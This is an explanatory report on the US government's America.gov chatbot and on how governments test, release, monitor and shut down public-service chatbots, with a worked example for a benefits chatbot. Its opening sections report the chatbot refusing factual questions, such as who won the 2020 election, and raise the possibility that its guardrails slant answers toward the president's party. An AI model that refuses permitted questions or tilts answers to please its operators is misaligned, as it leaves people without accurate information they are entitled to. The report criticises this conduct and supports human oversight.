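The US government's chatbot, America.gov, changed some of its answers within hours of its launch, and nobody outside the government could tell why. President Trump launched it on 29 September 2026 and signed an executive order setting it up. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer questions using information from about 29,000 government websites, a figure that *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes from the site.

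On its first day, the chatbot contradicted President Trump's claim that he won the 2020 election, saying that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. Stan cites an Associated Press report that the site began refusing political questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes the chatbot answering the same question on 29 September and refusing it on the 30th. But it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever.

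The change did not reach everyone. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports the results that journalists at Axios compared on 30 September. At about 9:15 in the morning, Lotz asked who had won the 2020 election, and the chatbot replied that it does not provide political commentary. Questions about the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace got similar refusals. The chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won, while the answer a colleague in Florida got depended on how the question was worded. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers like those of the first day.

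Experts gave Lotz several possible explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, suggested that the model may treat such questions as borderline political, so that chance decides each time. The two models might also handle them differently, or the site might be reusing stored answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause but said the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. The GSA did not immediately respond to questions about the guardrails. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site.

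Stored answers would complicate any test of this chatbot. According to America.gov, it may reuse some answers for up to two hours. If it stored a refusal that happened by chance, everyone who asked the same question in the next two hours could get that refusal. A tester who ran the question five times in ten minutes could record a consistent failure that disappeared later that day. Testers should switch off the storage or leave more than two hours between runs.

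The operators could probably settle the matter from their logs, which should show which model answered, whether the answer was stored, and which instructions were in force. Outsiders could tell much more if the government published a dated list of changes. Without one, they can't distinguish a routine repair from a political order to keep quiet.

Health questions raise the same issue with higher stakes. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published on 30 September, CBS News medical correspondent Gounder reported putting 37 questions to the chatbot on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and said it got some right and some wrong. The test was directed, so it gives no overall error rate. Even 37 good answers to randomly chosen questions would have ruled out only a failure rate above about 8 percent. The chatbot's health answers cite the CDC and other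 agencies, so they also depend on what those agencies decide to publish.

It is unclear what testing preceded the launch, or whether the government has tested the chatbot systematically since. For now the site only answers questions and links to official pages. The executive order gives the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) until late December 2026 to tell federal agencies how to connect their larger online services to the site. From early 2027 people should be able to use it for tasks such as enrolling in Medicare, and an unexplained refusal by the chatbot could then stop an application.

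### Citizens as test subjects

Critics of testing in public object that it experiments on people who never agreed to take part. New York, for example, left restaurant owners and tenants to discover MyCity's faults. A drug trial also exposes people to risk, but the researchers must get consent, limit the number of patients and stop if the harm is too great. A government that opens a chatbot to everyone at once and then watches what happens takes none of these precautions.

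Supporters of continuous testing can reply that a government can first release a chatbot to a small group who know they are testing it, then stop to review the results. DSIT limited GOV.UK Chat's app pilot to 2,000 users and four weeks, after which the team would remove access. A more cautious department could first show the answers only to helpline advisers, who would check each one before passing it on.

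This reply is strong but incomplete. A small group asks too few questions to reveal rare failures, so later, larger stages will still expose people to errors the team has not seen. Clicking "I understand" is also weaker consent than a patient gives to a doctor. Staged access seems fair where the department can find the people it misinformed and repair the harm. It is much harder to defend where the loss is permanent, as when a family has already been evicted. On those subjects, the chatbot should send people to an adviser or the official page.

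### What official frameworks require

Most government advice on testing AI is not binding, and none of the main documents specifies how accurate a chatbot must be. The British framework for testers across the public sector, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, states that it is not "a checklist or a rigid standard". It advises teams to test in proportion to the risk, possibly with an external audit for the riskiest systems. For major changes, testing usually ends with a report that recommends release, release with conditions or more work. Before release, teams should be able to override the system, undo its actions, shut it down and measure how long a shutdown takes. They should retest whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes.

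The numbers in the framework are examples. Yorke notes one in which reviewers must judge more than 80 percent of sampled outputs acceptable. That threshold would be far too loose for a benefits chatbot, since it would allow nearly one answer in five to be unacceptable, however harmful those answers were.

Yorke compared 37 British and European Union documents on public bodies' use of AI. Under both sets of documents, organisations should test before use, monitor afterwards and retest after changes, but they are largely left to choose their own measures and pass marks. Some British guidance recommends running the same question several times but does not state how closely the answers must agree. It also seldom specifies what happens if a system fails a check.

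The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds that the providers themselves choose in advance. A public authority that builds on a bought-in model and releases the result under its own name may itself be the provider. A chatbot that assesses whether a person is eligible for benefits is probably high-risk, while one that only explains the rules may not be.

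American federal agencies also have binding rules. OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires them to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards, but sets no accuracy figure. AI counts as high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. America.gov in its present form might not qualify, but a version that handled benefit applications would be much more likely to.

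The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It recommends testing before deployment and regularly during use, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority drafted a voluntary starter kit in 2025 that recommends testing applications for hallucinations, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

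Leaving the numbers open makes sense because a chatbot that gives library opening hours needs a different limit from one that advises people facing eviction. But it also lets a department choose its limit after seeing the score. A government could prevent this without setting any limit centrally, by making departments publish their limits before testing starts. They would also have to publish in advance which questions count. When Yorke dropped the questions on which the eight setups disagreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79 percent, although its answers had not changed.

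### A worked regime for a benefits chatbot

The following example uses a hypothetical department whose chatbot will answer a million questions about benefits a year. All the figures and thresholds are illustrative, and a real department would have to replace them with its own.

The department first sorts questions by how serious a wrong answer could be. An error is high-severity if it could cause someone to lose a benefit, a home or more than £500, a sum many claimants could not cover from savings. It is medium-severity if they could lose £20 to £500, and low-severity otherwise. Call records suggest that 5 percent of questions could lead to a high-severity error, 20 percent to a medium one and 75 percent to a low one.

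The testers report to the head of audit rather than to the team that built the chatbot, and some come from welfare charities. They do not share their test questions with the builders. New York's experience supports this separation, since its auditors found that the city had overstated MyCity's accuracy.

#### Tests before release

Experts list 40 rules where a mistake would be severe and write a directed suite for each. Each suite has eight cases with five wordings per case, and each wording is run five times, for a total of 200 runs. The experts read one answer to each wording, and a model grader compares the other four with it. The experts also read any answer the grader flags as different in substance. If it flags a tenth of the 160 answers it checks, the experts read 56 answers per rule instead of 200.

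They also grade a stratified sample of real questions from call records, with 950 high-severity, 300 medium-severity and 300 low-severity questions. The department publishes these criteria before running any test.

| Measure | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors in each rule's directed suite | None in 200 runs | At best, this rules out a rate above 1.5% on such questions |
| Severe errors in the high-severity sample | At most 1 in 950 | The true rate is then very probably below 0.5%, or 250 severe errors a year |
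| Overall accuracy, after subtracting the margin of error | Above 85% | The helpline scored 85% on the same questions, graded blind |
| Share of in-scope questions answered | At least 75% | Otherwise the chatbot could pass by declining anything difficult |
| Directed questions whose conclusion changes within five runs | At most 5% | An older model exceeded this slightly in Yorke's simpler task, so a current one should manage it |
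| Accuracy gap between standard English and other languages or dialects | At most 5 points | With 300 pairs of questions, a gap below about 4 points could be chance |
| Agreement between two experts on 200 answers (kappa) | At least 0.7 | If each fails 10% of answers, they then share about seven failures in ten |
| Planted severe errors that the model grader catches | At least 95 of 100 | Its true catch rate is then probably at least 89% |

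A good chatbot can fail these tests by bad luck. If the true rate of severe errors in high-severity answers is 0.1 percent, well within the limit, the chatbot passes the test on 950 answers only about three times in four. With the same error rate in the directed suites, about seven of the 40 rules would fail. The team may repair each failure once, and the testers then retest the rule with new wordings. If the rule fails again, the router sends questions about it to the official page. Allowing more attempts would make a bad chatbot more likely to pass by luck.

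#### Opening in stages

The department then opens the chatbot in stages. The table is for a chatbot that makes severe errors at the highest rate the sample test allows, which is 0.5 percent of high-severity answers, or one in 4,000 answers overall.

| Stage | Questions | Severe errors | Questions on a topic that is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline advisers check every answer, for 4 weeks | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
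| 2,000 volunteers, for 4 weeks | 8,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 20,000 randomly invited claimants, for 8 weeks | 80,000 | 20 | 16 |
| Everyone, for the first year | 1,000,000 | 250 | 200 |

GOV.UK Chat used the same limit of 2,000 volunteers, which keeps the expected number of severe errors small enough for staff to deal with each affected person individually. The department then invites claimants at random, because volunteers may ask easier questions than other claimants. It moves to the next stage only when it has investigated every known severe error and the chatbot still meets the accuracy criteria on the current stage's questions.

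#### Monitoring, correction and shutdown

After release, experts grade 150 answers a week, 50 of them high-severity. Users can report an answer with one tap, and welfare charities can contact the testers directly. Someone reads every report of a possible severe error within one working day.

If two experts confirm a severe error, the router sends all questions about that rule to the official page the same day. With 50,000 high-severity questions a year spread evenly over 40 rules, a consistent failure on one rule would mislead three or four more people each day.

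The department then searches its records for everyone who got the same wrong answer and sends each person a correction within five working days. A British claimant usually has only one month to challenge a benefit decision, so a slower correction may come too late. The department also waives any penalty caused by the error and extends any deadline the person missed because of it.

Contacting users requires a link between a stored answer and a person, which reduces privacy. The order that set up America.gov, for example, forbids the site from creating a central system of records on Americans. The department could attach the correction to the conversation in the app, so staff would never need the user's name.

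The rule for shutting down the whole chatbot uses the weekly sample. If the severe error rate were at the 0.5 percent limit, experts would find two or more severe errors among 50 high-severity answers about once in 38 weeks, and three or more about once in nine years. The department therefore checks 200 more answers immediately if they find two, and switches the chatbot off if they find three, until the testers have found the cause. It practises the shutdown twice a year, because a shutdown works only if people can still reach an adviser. The British framework warns that staff may gradually lose the skills they need when a system fails.

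#### Retesting after a change

Each change goes through an automated release gate, a program that runs the tests and applies fixed rules to the results. The gate that Maiorano built for a marketing assistant can promote a version, reject it, or hold it for people to examine if it narrowly misses a threshold. It rejected two versions because too few of their answers cited evidence, and it would have promoted both without that measure. The company set several thresholds below what the assistant normally achieved, such as requiring 80 percent success where earlier versions had managed about 92 to 95 percent. Setting thresholds this way helps to detect a breakdown without constant false alarms, but it is little guide to how much harm a department should accept.

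The benefits department uses stricter rules. Its gate holds a change to the instructions if any conclusion in the 8,000 directed runs differs from one the experts have approved, and rejects the change if an expert then finds a severe error. When a source page changes, the department runs the test suites that depend on it. A new model has to pass every test that the first version passed.

#### Expert hours

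The estimates assume five minutes to grade an answer and six hours to write a suite for one rule. They also assume that in the first year the department changes its instructions 12 times, its model twice and an important source page 50 times.

| Work | Hours before release | Hours in the first year after |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by severity and writing directed suites | 280 | |
| Reading answers from directed suites | 190 | |
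| Grading samples, including languages and second opinions | 170 | 650 |
| Checking the model grader | 20 | |
| Retesting repairs and changes | 30 | 1,350 |
| Investigating users' reports | | 260 |
| Total | 690 | 2,260 |

Five experts could do the pre-release work in about a month. Keeping the assurance up to date takes more than three times as much expert time, or about one and a third full-time posts. A department that pays only for testing before launch has therefore paid for less than a quarter of the first year's work. Over a million questions, the whole regime takes about 11 seconds of expert time per question.

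The total depends most on the number of high-severity rules. If the department found 400 of them instead of 40, writing the suites and reading the answers would take about 4,300 hours before release. The department would then probably do better to release the chatbot for a few benefits first and add the others as their suites are ready.
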